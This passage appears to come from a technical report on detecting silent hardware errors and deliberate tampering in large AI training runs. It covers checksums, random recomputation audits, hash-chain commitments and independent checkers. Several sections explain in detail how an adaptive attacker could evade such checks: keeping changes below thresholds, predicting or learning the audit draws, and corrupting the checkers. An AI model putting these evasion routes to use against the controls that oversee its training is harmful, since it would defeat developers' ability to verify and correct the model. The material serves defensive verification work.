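AEGIS also issues warnings about discrepancies too small to trigger a recomputation. GPUs that do the same work on different data should show similar discrepancies, so a GPU stands out if its discrepancy is, for example, a million times higher than the 90th percentile of its group. AEGIS issued 21 such warnings in production. Eleven came from GPUs that later proved faulty, and six came from one highly suspect GPU whose fault offline tools could not reproduce. Three came from different GPUs during the model's warm-up, when unusual values are common.

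### What AEGIS costs and what it found

With row checksums and fingerprints but no sampling, AEGIS slowed training by 1.6 per cent on average in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. Row checksums miss part of the backward pass. Adding column checksums to cover it raised the average slowdown to about 2.3 per cent and the maximum to 2.6 per cent.

The operator can reduce the overhead by checking each operation only some of the time. Overhead falls roughly in proportion to the sampling rate, so ByteDance set a limit on overhead and adjusted how often the checksums ran to fit it. On production jobs of around 10,000 GPUs the overhead was 0.86 per cent, which would add about 19 hours to the example run. Sampling works well for a defective chip that keeps producing errors, because even infrequent checks will probably catch one of them eventually. It is likely to miss an error that happens only once.

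AEGIS found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of use, and they came from 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an undefined loss. Fingerprints caught 12 of the 18, and checksums and outlier warnings caught the other six. ByteDance ran the checksums only sparingly, so these counts can't be used to compare how sensitive the checks are.

All of these faults recurred on the same GPUs, at intervals from seconds to days. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot and produced errors again a month later. Incidents became less frequent as ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, falling from 13 in the first half of the period (one per 1.3 million GPU-hours) to five in the second (one per 3.5 million). A run the size of the example would have about 16 incidents at the earlier rate and six at the later one.

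Meta's incident rate is similar to the later figure. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day run. If that run used 16,000 GPUs throughout, it had one incident per 3.5 million GPU-hours. However, Meta was not running AEGIS, and its count may leave out errors that nobody noticed.

To look for errors that AEGIS had missed, Lei and colleagues periodically replayed training work and investigated unexpected crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error arose in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. They acknowledge that others may have gone undetected.

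They also tested AEGIS on eight machines with known faults, running a training job ten times on each. AEGIS caught all eight, although no single check caught them all. The GPU vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught two. Those tests have found about 70 per cent of faulty GPUs elsewhere, but ByteDance had screened these machines before putting them to work, so the easily found faults were gone. The comparison shows that a GPU can pass a thorough test and still corrupt training, but not how many faulty GPUs AEGIS would find in a new cluster, because all eight machines had already shown signs of their faults.

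### Checking the most vulnerable parts

AEGIS checks the most common operations. *TrainSDC* describes a system of the same name that concentrates on the operations where an error does the most lasting damage. To find them, the team injected faults into two small models and tracked the loss to the end of the run. In the forward pass, the worst lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the values that attention compares to decide which words matter to each other. These errors barely moved the loss at first, while errors elsewhere in the forward pass often caused a large jump that later faded.

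TrainSDC responds with three measures:

- It computes the queries and keys twice in every layer and compares fingerprints.
- In a few layers, it measures how much each block of the model changes the size of the values passing through it. It compares each GPU with the median of the others and repeats the whole step if one stands out.
- In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵ and divides them by the same factor before updating the weights. Flipping a bit in the exponent of a very small number often makes it enormous, while the same flip in a larger number tends to shrink it. The scaling therefore limits the harm from an error without detecting it.

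The overhead was 1.65 per cent for a Llama model with one billion weights and 6.76 per cent for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The system caught 71 per cent of faults on Llama and 63 per cent on Qwen. These figures cover only the forward pass, where 403 of the 813 faults in each run occurred. The system caught every error in the queries and keys, so every fault it missed was in an operation that it only monitored. On Llama it caught 43 per cent of faults that corrupted ten values and 86 per cent of those that corrupted 100,000.

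There was one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, a rate of 0.06 per cent. A more sensitive setting would have required much more recomputation. In a separate test on Llama, the strictest threshold caught all 48 small faults but also flagged 33 of 200 healthy steps, which would mean repeating about a sixth of the run. Relaxing the threshold until the false alarms stopped reduced the number of faults caught to 17.

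When injected faults corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training diverged on both models, while training protected by the system ended close to the fault-free result. But the tests used only six GPUs, and the injected errors were temporary, so they disappeared when the system repeated the step. ByteDance's faults kept coming back on the same GPUs, though erratically enough that an immediate repeat would often have worked. Repeating the step would still have left the defective GPU in the cluster.

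### Why these figures do not carry over to an attacker

Every detection rate above comes from defective chips or from errors that researchers injected at random. A recall of 71 per cent means that 71 per cent of a particular mixture of random errors raised an alarm. An adaptive attacker who knows what triggers a recomputation can restrict himself to changes that don't trigger it, and recall for those changes is zero.

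Recall also works differently when errors are deliberate. If each of five random faults independently had a 71 per cent chance of detection, all five would escape only 0.2 per cent of the time. Deliberate changes that stay below a threshold are not independent, because the same weakness lets all of them through as long as the operator leaves the rule unchanged.

A lower threshold would leave an attacker less room to go undetected, but the Llama test shows how quickly healthy steps start to set off alarms. Some room will always remain because the threshold has to allow for normal variation between training steps.

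The more exact checks can still miss deliberate tampering. The row sums in the matrix example reveal almost any accidental error, but errors that cancel within a row leave the sum unchanged. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, but a person could arrange it, so a check against tampering needs secret random weights in the sum. XOR fingerprints are also meant for accidents and don't protect against someone who chooses the data. An operator can replace them with cryptographic hashes, which take some extra computing time.

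A better formula would not help if the attacker controls the GPU that computes it. SpareTrain, AEGIS and, when it recomputes queries and keys, TrainSDC all run their checks on the GPU that did the original work. AEGIS's sampling doesn't solve this, because the GPU decides whether to check an operation while running it, so an attacker on that machine can see the decision before the result is final.

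Comparisons between machines, such as Google's and SDCHunter's, are harder to subvert because the attacker would need to control more of the cluster, but they still start only when something looks wrong.

A crude change to the gradients would probably set off several of these systems, so an attacker would have to make smaller changes or take over the checking software too. But nobody has measured how much harm those smaller changes could do, so the operator can't convert an overhead of, say, 0.86 per cent into a probability of catching the attacker. To get that probability, the operator has to choose which steps to recompute regardless of whether they look suspicious.

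## How likely is a random audit to catch tampering?

In a random audit, the devices first submit a commitment, a short fingerprint (hash) of a piece of work's result, so that later changes can be detected. The operator then recomputes the piece with probability *q*, the audit rate, whether or not it looks suspicious.

Suppose the pieces are whole training steps, and recomputing a tampered step always exposes it. If the attacker tampers with one step, he escapes with probability 1 − *q*. If he tampers with *k* steps and the draws are independent, he escapes only when all *k* draws miss, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The operator therefore catches him with probability

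1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

At an audit rate of 1 per cent, the chance of catching the attacker is 1 per cent with one tampered step, 9.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. The table shows how many tampered steps it takes for that chance to reach 50, 95 or 99 per cent.

| Audit rate | Recomputation in the example run | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21,600 GPU-hours | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
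| 1% | 216,000 GPU-hours | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 1.08 million GPU-hours | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 2.16 million GPU-hours | 7 | 29 | 44 |

An audit that recomputes a random fraction *q* of the steps has about a 95 per cent chance of catching an attacker who tampers with 3/*q* steps, and about a 99 per cent chance at 4.6/*q* steps. The recomputation adds a fraction *q* to the work of the run, so using ten times as much compute for audits cuts the number of steps an attacker can tamper with at the same risk of detection to about a tenth.

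The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. In the example run, 299 steps are 0.3 per cent of the training, or about six and a half hours. If the attacker altered a tenth of the run instead of 1 per cent, the operator could catch him with far fewer audits. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SciCheck*, a system for checking other scientists' training runs, that auditing 29 randomly chosen segments gives a 95 per cent chance of exposing a run in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated. Recomputing 29 steps of the example run would take 0.03 per cent of its compute. If the attacker altered only one step, a 95 per cent chance of catching him requires recomputing 95 per cent of the run.

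The principle predates large AI models. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) deals with large calculations that a supervisor splits among many participants, some of whom may return made-up results. If the supervisor has a one-half chance of catching each attempt, a participant who cheats ten times has about a one in a thousand chance of never being caught.

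### How long detection takes

If the attacker alters every step from some point on, a random audit of 1 per cent of steps first checks a tampered step after 100 steps on average. In the example run, those 100 steps take 2.2 hours, and repeating them takes 21,600 GPU-hours. If the attacker alters only one step in a hundred, the average wait is 10,000 steps, or nine days. The expected number of tampered steps before detection is the same in both cases, but in the second the operator has to go back to a much older checkpoint.

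The first audit to catch tampering also reveals little about when the tampering began, because on average 99 tampered steps will have gone undetected by then. An operator who rolls back only to the checkpoint before the exposed step may therefore resume from weights that the attacker has already changed. Finding the first tampered step requires recomputing the earlier part of the run. The safe alternative is to return to a checkpoint from before the attacker could have gained access.

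### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, the comparison is exact, and the checker is honest. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, adds that the set of tampered steps must be final before the draw. An attacker who could foresee the draws, or who controlled some of the checkers, would face a lower rate than *q*.

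If recomputing a tampered step exposes it only with probability *d*, the audit catches each tampered step with probability *qd*. With *q* at 1 per cent and *d* at one half, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes 598 tampered steps, compared with 299 if recomputation always exposed tampering. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) allows for this in the proof for its auditing system. When the system recomputes a step, it compares all the optimizer's records, but only a compressed summary of the weights and one weight chosen at random. The provable chance that a tampered step escapes is therefore higher than 1 − *q*. In experiments that recomputed 1 per cent of steps, the measured detection rates matched the theoretical estimates almost exactly.

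Nguyen and colleagues also tested the prediction on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They fabricated part of each training record and then recomputed ten randomly chosen 50-step segments.

| Share of the run fabricated | Highest predicted share escaping | Measured share escaping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The worst result, 49 per cent, came from an image classifier, where tampering escaped detection in 22 of 45 runs. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws picked a fabricated segment. This was expected in about 30 per cent of runs and happened in 47 per cent, a large gap but in a small sample. In the remaining run, the checker recomputed a partly fabricated segment, but the difference fell within the tolerance. Chance therefore explains most of the excess.

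The formula also counts only the steps in which the attacker interferes, not the later steps that start from the altered weights. As Xia and colleagues point out, a step computed correctly from altered weights is still a correct step. If the attacker alters only step 500, a recomputation of step 501 starts from the altered weights and gives the same result as the original, so auditing step 501 doesn't reveal the tampering.

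### Why the cost is more than *q*

Recomputing a step requires its exact starting state. If the operator saves that state only every *N* steps, the checker has to start from the last saved state and work forward, computing (*N* + 1)/2 steps on average to check one. At an audit rate of *q*, this adds *q*(*N* + 1)/2 to the work when each audit runs separately. If the operator saves the state at every step, the added work is *q*. If the operator saves it every 100 steps, an audit rate of 1 per cent would add about 50 per cent. The replay also checks the steps it passes through, so the extra work improves detection somewhat, but far less than the same compute would if spread evenly over the run.

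Liu and Sharma avoid storing a long history by randomly choosing whether to audit each step directly after it runs. The system copies the optimizer's records to ordinary memory during the step. If the step is chosen, the system recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones. It can then discard the copy.

Recording takes time at every step, whether or not an audit follows. In Liu and Sharma's tests with a model of two billion weights on two GPUs, training with 1 per cent of steps audited took up to 19 per cent longer than normal. Repeating the audited steps accounts for only about one of those 19 percentage points. The rest comes from work such as taking fingerprints of the weights and copying records.

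Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found similar overhead for fine-tuning on a cloud provider's machines. Their system, AFTUNE, lengthened the training of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, by 11 to 28 per cent, not counting any audits.

If recording slowed the example run by the same proportion as in Liu and Sharma's tests, it would add around 16 days, while recomputation would add less than one. The recording overhead should be lower, because the time to fingerprint the weights does not grow with the amount of text in a batch, and a 78-second step leaves more time to do it while training continues. Jin and colleagues also found that larger models had lower relative overhead. But neither group measured a run close to that size, so an operator should expect a total overhead of at least about *q*.

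### Checking gradients before the update

In the deterministic scheme of Gupta and Vaidya, the coordinator has at least *f* + 1 workers compute every piece of data, where *f* is the largest number of dishonest workers. Their randomised scheme keeps the same checks but runs them only in some steps:

1. The workers compute their gradients once each, as in ordinary training, and send them to the coordinator.
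2. Before it updates the weights, the coordinator decides at random, with probability *q*, whether to check this step.
3. If it checks, *f* more workers compute every piece of data. A mismatch brings in another *f* workers, a majority vote and the exclusion of the dishonest ones, as in the scheme that checks every step.

The order matters because a worker has to send its gradient before it can know whether the coordinator will check. Suppose a dishonest worker tampers in each step with probability at least *p*. Each step then exposes it with probability at least *qp*, and it stays unidentified after *t* steps with probability at most

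(1 − *qp*)ᵗ

If five dishonest workers each tamper in 10 per cent of steps and the audit rate is 1 per cent, the chance that any given one remains undiscovered falls below 1 per cent after 4,603 steps, or about four days of the example run. By then, that worker has tampered about 460 times on average, in line with the table above.

Gupta and Vaidya show that the expected computation efficiency, which is 1 in ordinary training, is at least

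1 − *q* · 2*f* / (2*f* + 1)

The formula gives an efficiency of 99.1 per cent in this case, but it understates the extra work because it averages the efficiencies of individual steps. A checked step in which every piece needs 2*f* + 1 copies takes eleven times the normal work. If 1 per cent of steps are like that, total work rises by 10 per cent, and the run uses only 91 per cent of the gradients it computes. Most checks will find no mismatch and stop at six copies, which brings the increase down to about 5 per cent. The example run would then take 94.5 days, compared with 540 days if everything were computed six times.

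The extra work is therefore closer to *qf* than to *q*. Gupta and Vaidya mention that the coordinator could instead recompute the gradients itself. This removes the factor of *f*, because one trusted recomputation replaces *f* untrusted ones, but the coordinator then needs enough computing power to do it.

If five workers each tamper in 10 per cent of steps, 41 per cent of steps include at least one altered gradient, and the coordinator lets 99 per cent of those steps through until it has identified the dishonest workers. Gupta and Vaidya accept this because the training methods they analyse converge to a minimum of the loss from any starting point, so training eventually recovers once the tampering stops. That argument is weaker for a language model, whose training ends after a fixed number of steps and can settle on many different sets of weights. An operator who wants the model that honest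 training would have produced also has to roll back the training run.

They also propose adjusting *q* during the run. At each step the coordinator picks the rate that minimises

(1 − λ)(1 − *E*)² + λ*F*²

where *E* is the expected efficiency, *F* is the probability of a faulty update, and λ = 1 − e^(−loss). When the loss is high, λ is close to 1, avoiding faulty updates takes priority and the coordinator checks often. As the loss falls, it checks less, and once it has identified every dishonest worker it stops.

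With numbers typical of language models, the rule requires a lot of checking. The largest model of Altenbernd and colleagues finished training at a loss of 3.26. At that loss, with the same five workers, the best checking rate is 84 per cent. With five extra copies per check, the run would take more than five times the normal work. At a loss of 1, the rate drops to 26 per cent. The coordinator also has to know *p*. If the workers tampered in 1 per cent of steps instead of 10, the rate at a loss of 3.26 would fall to 7 per cent, so the rule requires the least checking when tampering is rare and hardest to find.

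Gupta and Vaidya's paper is purely theoretical, and its scheme relies on a trusted coordinator that receives every gradient separately. Large clusters normally have no such machine, because the GPUs combine their gradients among themselves through AllReduce. To use the scheme there, an operator would need each GPU to commit to its gradient before the exchange.

### Whole steps, device-steps or longer intervals

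So far each audit has covered a whole training step. The operator could instead audit individual device-steps, choosing each independently with probability *q*. In the example run at 1 per cent, this means recomputing about 100 of the 10,000 device-steps in every step, rather than all 10,000 in one step out of a hundred. The expected compute is the same, but the chance of detection can be very different.

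Suppose the attacker tampers with *m* devices in a single step. Recomputing whole steps catches him with probability *q*, however large *m* is, because a single draw decides everything. With independent draws for each device-step, he has to escape *m* of them, and the operator catches him with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If he tampers with one device, both methods give 1 per cent. With 100 devices, the second gives 63 per cent.

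Auditing in larger units reduces the evidence that the provider must store and send. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced training, saves the training state only at the ends of intervals and recomputes randomly chosen intervals in full. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the provider stores and sends about 2,000 times less evidence than if it saved the state at every step. The scheme added 14.3 per cent to the computation in a test on the language model Qwen3.

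The example run has only 50 such intervals. At an audit rate of 1 per cent, there is a 60 per cent chance that the operator would recompute none of them. The table compares the three units at that rate, assuming all the tampering falls inside one interval.

| Tampering | 2,000-step intervals | Whole steps | Device-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 device in 1 step | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 devices in 1 step | 1% | 1% | 63% |
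| 1 device in 100 steps | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 100 devices in 100 steps | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

For the same compute, auditing smaller units is at least as likely to catch tampering as auditing larger ones. The advantage is greatest when the attacker has tampered with many devices or many steps, and there is none when the change is confined to one device in one step.

Checking device-steps also has a practical advantage, because it keeps about 100 spare GPUs steadily busy, while checking whole steps takes either the entire cluster for 78 seconds at a time or a second cluster. But device-step checks need more records. Until the draw is over, the operator must keep the values that arrived from neighbouring devices for every device-step that might be picked. Recomputing a gradient also doesn't cover what happens after it leaves the device, so the operator must separately check that the devices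 combined the committed gradients correctly and applied the right update.

Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few consecutive steps, and records the values that cross block boundaries. They calculated the chance that a client who audits 30 per cent of blocks would catch someone altering a fifth of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at one point in training. With four layers per block, the alteration touches two blocks and the chance is 51 per cent. With two layers per block, it touches four blocks and the chance rises to 76 per cent.

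Smaller blocks mean more edges to record. Shrinking blocks from four layers and eight steps to two layers and four steps raised the training slowdown from 21 to 36 per cent. An operator therefore uses some of the compute saved by auditing less to keep the records that make small audits possible.

### Independent draws or a fixed quota?

An operator could also decide in advance to audit exactly *s* of the run's *N* steps. If the attacker tampers with *k* of them, the number of possible samples that avoid all the tampered steps gives the exact detection probability:

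1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For ten audits in a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues get 5.0 per cent for one tampered step, 22.8 per cent for five and 40.9 per cent for ten. Independent draws at 5 per cent give 5.0, 22.6 and 40.1 per cent, so the quota is slightly better. It also makes the cost predictable, though this matters little in a long run. With independent draws at 1 per cent, the example run would have about 1,000 audits, and the actual number would usually fall between 940 and 1,060.

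The quota has a serious weakness if the operator reveals the draws during training. Nguyen and colleagues describe this weakness in their own design, in which the scientist commits to results one epoch (a full pass through the data) at a time and deletes the segments that the checker doesn't ask for. This cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But once all the planned audits are done, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Independent draws don't have this problem, because the scientist can't use past audits to predict future ones.

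A compromise is to audit one step in every block of 100 and make the draw only after the block ends. If the operator made the draw earlier and the attacker found out, he could tamper freely for the rest of the block. If he tampers with all 100 steps of a block, the operator is certain to catch him, compared with a 63 per cent chance for independent draws. If he tampers with one step in each of 100 blocks, both methods give 63 per cent. Blocks also limit the gap between audits. With independent draws, the longest gap in the example run would typically be around 700 steps, or 15 hours. However, the operator has to keep the starting states of all 100 steps until the draw, or replay part of the block to rebuild the one it needs.

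### Aiming audits at suspicious steps

Audit rates can vary across steps and workers. Gupta and Vaidya suggest checking unusual gradients more often and giving each worker a reliability score, so that the coordinator checks workers with poor records more often. Xia and colleagues built a version of this for fine-tuning. The auditor ranks the steps by the change in loss and the size of the weight update, uses part of its budget to check the highest-ranked steps, and draws the rest of its checks from the remaining steps.

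They tested the ranking on 200-step runs of a model with seven billion weights. The top group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, they compared how long aimed and uniform auditing took to reach a 90 per cent chance of checking an altered step. Aimed auditing took 49 and 67 per cent less time for two kinds of learning-rate change, but 38 per cent more when the skipped updates all fell outside the top group. They chose how many steps to audit using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not have.

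An adaptive attacker knows how the ranking works, and in outsourced training he also writes the records it uses, so he may be able to make tampered steps look normal. The operator can therefore count only on the audit rate for normal-looking steps. If the operator moves half of a 1 per cent audit budget to suspicious steps, that rate falls to about 0.5 per cent, and the number of tampered steps needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection doubles from 299 to 598.

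## Can the attacker predict the checks or corrupt the checker?

The detection formula assumes that the attacker cannot predict which steps will be recomputed and that the checker is honest. An attacker who can predict those steps can leave them alone and tamper with others, and one who controls the checker can make it report a match whatever the recomputation gives.

### Commit first, draw second

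A sound audit follows a fixed order:

1. Before training, the operator records what each device should compute, including the starting weights, the order of the data, the code and the random settings.
2. After each device-step, the device commits to its starting weights, its inputs and its gradient by sending hashes of them to a log on a machine it does not control.
3. The operator draws the device-steps to audit and, for each one, the checker that will recompute it.
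4. The checker fetches the data, confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results.

A hash is typically 32 bytes long, however much data it covers, and it is infeasible to find different data with the same hash. Once a device has sent its hashes, it therefore can't swap in a correct gradient when it learns that an audit is coming.

If a device could choose its own training data, it could train on the wrong text, commit to that text and pass the audit, because the checker would repeat the same computation on the same inputs. Su and colleagues prevent this by having the model's owner publish the dataset's hash, the data order, the random seeds and the learning rates before training. The later draw decides only which intervals the checkers open.

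A Merkle tree keeps the commitments for the example run's billion device-steps manageable. For each training step, the logging system hashes each of the 10,000 device records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. This takes 14 rounds. The operator has to protect only the roots, which total 3.2 MB for the whole run. To prove that a record belongs to a root, the storage system supplies the 14 neighbouring hashes on the record's path, 448 bytes in total, and the checker recomputes the path. Changing the record or moving it elsewhere in the tree would give a different root.

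A machine can submit a hash and later fail to produce the data behind it. If the operator excused missing data, an attacker would discard the data whenever an audit selected a step he had altered. The operator therefore has to treat missing data as a failed audit or rebuild the data from an earlier checkpoint.

### Linking each step to the next

Recomputing a step shows that its result follows from its starting weights, but not that the previous step produced those weights. Each step's record therefore also contains a hash of the weights and optimizer records before the step, a hash of them afterwards, and a hash of the previous record. This makes the log a hash chain, in which nobody can change an old record without changing every later one.

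The operator compares the hash of the weights at the end of each step with the hash at the start of the next. This takes no recomputation, so it can cover all 100,000 steps. If an attacker alters the weights between two steps, the hashes won't match unless the attacker also reports a false one. In that case the device computes its gradient from weights that don't match the reported hash, and recomputing that device-step exposes the difference. The audits can therefore catch the change at their usual rate.

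Liu and Sharma build such a chain, with a signature on every record. A verifier who knows the initial state can follow the chain to the delivered model. Su and colleagues commit to one ordered sequence of states, so the end of one interval is also the start of the next. They also check that the first state matches the agreed initial model and the last matches the delivered model.

SciCheck does not compare the hashes where segments join. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a scientist could therefore commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another, and that comparing the hashes would prevent this.

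Jin and colleagues report that hashing takes up most of AFTUNE's recording time because it occupies the GPU and holds up training. They shorten it by cutting each array of numbers into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and hashing the resulting list on a CPU. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, suggest hashing the data in the network cards as they travel between machines, though they know of no published design that does this. This would free the GPU and make the commitment on a different device from the one under suspicion.

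### Who makes the draw?

An operator that trusts its staff can draw its audits with an ordinary random number generator on a machine outside the training cluster. If an insider might be the attacker, no single person should be able to see or set the draw. Two teams can make it jointly with a coin-flip protocol. Each team picks a random number, publishes its hash, and reveals the number once both hashes are public. The teams then combine the two numbers. Because each team commits before seeing the other's number, the result is random if at least one team chose at random. A team that refuses to reveal its number has to count as failing the audit.

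Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose coin-flip protocols for checks under international agreements, where neither side would trust the other's random number generator. Other designs use a public source that produces new random values at regular intervals. SciCheck uses the next block of a public ledger after the scientist has committed. OVIG (Su and colleagues) combines the provider's commitments with a later block or other public random value.

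The later value is essential because, if the draw depended only on the commitments, a dishonest provider could compute the draw in advance and keep adjusting the commitments until it missed his tampering. An audit with a 95 per cent chance of catching him would miss the tampering about once in twenty attempts, and he could make all the attempts in private.

### What happens if the attacker sees the draws

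If the attacker learns every draw before he acts, he can tamper only with unaudited steps, and the chance of catching him is zero at any audit rate. Even if the operator audited half of all steps, the attacker could safely tamper with the other 50,000 in the example run. A partial leak can be nearly as bad. If he learns the draws for just 1 per cent of the steps, and the audit rate is 1 per cent, he can safely tamper with about 990 of those 1,000 steps. Without the leak, tampering with 299 steps would give the operator a 95 per cent chance of catching him. The operator can avoid this risk by generating each draw only after the commitments for that step have arrived.

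The attacker gains less from seeing the random draws afterwards than from predicting them. Jin and colleagues point out that a cloud provider can see when a client's checks run, and so learn how often they happen and which parts of the model the client checks most. They prefer to audit only after training has finished, when the provider can no longer change anything.

For a developer protecting its own run, waiting until the end to audit would be a poor choice, because tampering on the first day would go undetected for 90 days and the operator would have to store the evidence for the whole run. Auditing during the run is safe if every device-step has the same chance of selection and the draws are independent, because earlier draws then reveal nothing about later ones, as they would under a fixed quota.

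No experiment in these papers shows that such secrecy holds against a determined attacker. Nguyen and colleagues drew SciCheck's segments at the start of each run and did not implement the ledger. This didn't affect their results, because none of the attacks they tried depended on which segments were drawn.

Liu and Sharma randomly decide whether to check a step only after its result has entered the chain, but the program that decides runs alongside the training it checks. They disguise the program's code and assume that a trainer with full user-level control of the training software, memory and storage cannot forge, copy or modify the program. An attacker with deeper access to the machine might defeat the disguise, and could then predict the checks and approve his own work. An operator with thousands of machines can avoid relying on the disguise by choosing the steps and running the checks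 on separate machines.

### When two runs agree on a wrong answer

A match between two runs is evidence of a correct result only if the same attacker could not have altered both. Running the second copy on another GPU prevents a compromised device from being used to check its own output, but both GPUs can still produce the same wrong result if they load the same altered software.

The compromised share β measures this risk. The operator audits a tampered step with probability *q* and picks a checker at random. With probability β, that checker belongs to the attacker and reports a match. With probability 1 − β, it is honest and exposes the tampering. Each tampered step therefore leads to detection with probability

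*q*(1 − β)

The table applies this to an audit rate of 1 per cent, using the same formula for repeated tampering as before.

| Compromised share (β) | Detection per tampered step | Detection after 100 tampered steps | Tampered steps for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 60% | 332 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | never |

A small compromised share of checkers, β, does little damage because the operator can compensate by raising the audit rate from *q* to *q*/(1 − β). At β = 10 per cent, a 1 per cent audit rate rises to 1.11 per cent. If every checker is compromised, no audit rate helps, and neither does running the whole job twice. A 1 per cent audit on independent checkers therefore protects better against tampering than full duplication on machines that share the attacker's software.

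The formula assumes that the attacker cannot know which machine will check his work. If machine A always checked machine B, an attacker who controlled both could tamper on B without risk, even if every other checker were honest. The operator should therefore draw the checker at random when it draws the step to audit, after the commitments are made.

An operator also rarely knows β. If it believes there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has altered a software library that every checker uses, its overall chance of catching the attacker cannot exceed 95 per cent, however many steps it audits. Beyond a certain audit rate, spending on a separate software build helps more than spending on more audits.

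### One checker per step or several?

Using several checkers for each audited step seems an obvious defence. It reduces the chance that the attacker controls the verdict, but for the same compute the operator can then audit fewer steps. Suppose the operator can afford to repeat 1 per cent of the run and β is 10 per cent:

| Checkers per audited step | Steps audited | Detection per tampered step |
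|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 0.90% |
| Two, where either can raise the alarm | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| Five, with a majority vote | 0.2% | 0.20% |

One checker per step gives the best detection in this case. With two checkers, the detection probability is (*q*/2)(1 − β²), which is lower than the *q*(1 − β) for one checker whenever β is below 100 per cent.

Extra checkers are useful against false alarms. A compromised checker can also report mismatches that never happened, and each false report could stop the run and trigger a rollback. The operator can handle these reports like mismatches between duplicate runs, by bringing in a third machine only after an alarm.

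Su and colleagues use a committee for every audit because a training provider whose result is rejected loses its payment and part of its deposit. They assume that most committee members are honest. If 10 per cent of the pool is dishonest and the operator picks five members at random, the chance of a dishonest majority is 0.9 per cent. The committee raises the total extra computation to roughly three times the audit rate. With five members and 2,000-step intervals, it was 3.1 per cent at an audit rate of 1 per cent, 14.3 per cent at 5 per cent and 28.4 per cent at 10 per cent.

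The operator can test its checkers by occasionally sending them a result it has deliberately altered. A lazy checker that approves everything will soon fail such a test. A checker working with the attacker may pass, because the attacker can tell it which steps he altered, and it can approve those while reporting every other mismatch.

### How separate should the checkers be?

Auditing 1 per cent of device-steps keeps about 100 GPUs busy in the example run, but the number drawn in each step will usually vary between 80 and 120. Because of this variation and the time needed to fetch and hash the data, the audit pool should be a little larger than 100 GPUs or allow a short queue.

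With eight GPUs per server, a separate pool of 100 checker GPUs fills about 13 servers, so an attacker who takes over one server controls about 8 per cent of the pool. If the operator instead drew its checkers from all 10,000 training GPUs, the attacker would need about 100 servers to reach the same share. But 13 separate servers are much easier to isolate. The operator can give them different administrators, keep them off the cluster's management network and watch them closely. Checkers drawn from the whole cluster would have none of these protections, and software that controls the cluster would control every checker.

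Each kind of separation protects against a different kind of access:

| What the checker does not share with the training cluster | What it guards against | What can still corrupt both |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | An attacker on one server | Stolen administrator credentials, altered common software |
| The administrators | One dishonest or hacked administrator | An altered library or driver |
| The software build | A tampered library or compiler | Altered chips or chip firmware of the same type |
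| The type of chip | A weakness in one chip design | Altered source code or a wrong specification |

A separate software build, compiled from reviewed source on a separate system, catches changes that someone made to the compiled training program. It doesn't catch errors in the source, because both builds will have them.

Checking on a different type of chip is the most awkward option. A developer could afford 100 GPUs from a second manufacturer, but not a second cluster of 10,000. However, chips of different types usually round differently, so the checker has to accept small discrepancies, and an attacker can try to keep any tampering within that tolerance. Su and colleagues calibrated OVIG's tolerance on nine Nvidia GPU models and one from AMD. Whether the tolerance leaves an attacker enough room to matter depends on the numerical differences between runs, and this is harder to determine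 when the checker is more independent.

Jin and colleagues reduce the client's dependence on the provider without moving the checker to another site. They run the check in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's operating system. The hardware signs a statement of what software is running there, which the client can verify remotely. This lets the client check training without receiving the model's weights. The client still has to trust the chip's maker, and Jin and colleagues do not consider attacks on the environment itself. The environment also has little memory, so AFTUNE checks small blocks of the model. A block of Qwen3-14B took between 30 and 122 seconds to check, depending on its size.

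### How much has to be stored?

The storage needed depends on the unit the operator audits and how soon the operator randomly chooses which units to audit. If the model in the example run has 400 billion weights, about as many as Llama 3 405B, and each weight requires three four-byte numbers, one saved state takes 4.8 TB.

| States the operator keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| Every step, for the whole run | 480 PB |
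| Every 100th step, for the whole run | 4.8 PB |
| The latest 100 steps | 480 TB |
| The latest step | 4.8 TB |

The operator can discard a state once it has made the draw for that step and finished any audit. If it draws immediately, it needs to keep only one or two recent states. If it draws once per block of 100 steps, it has to hold 480 TB, or 48 GB per GPU, which could be kept in ordinary server memory or on local disks.

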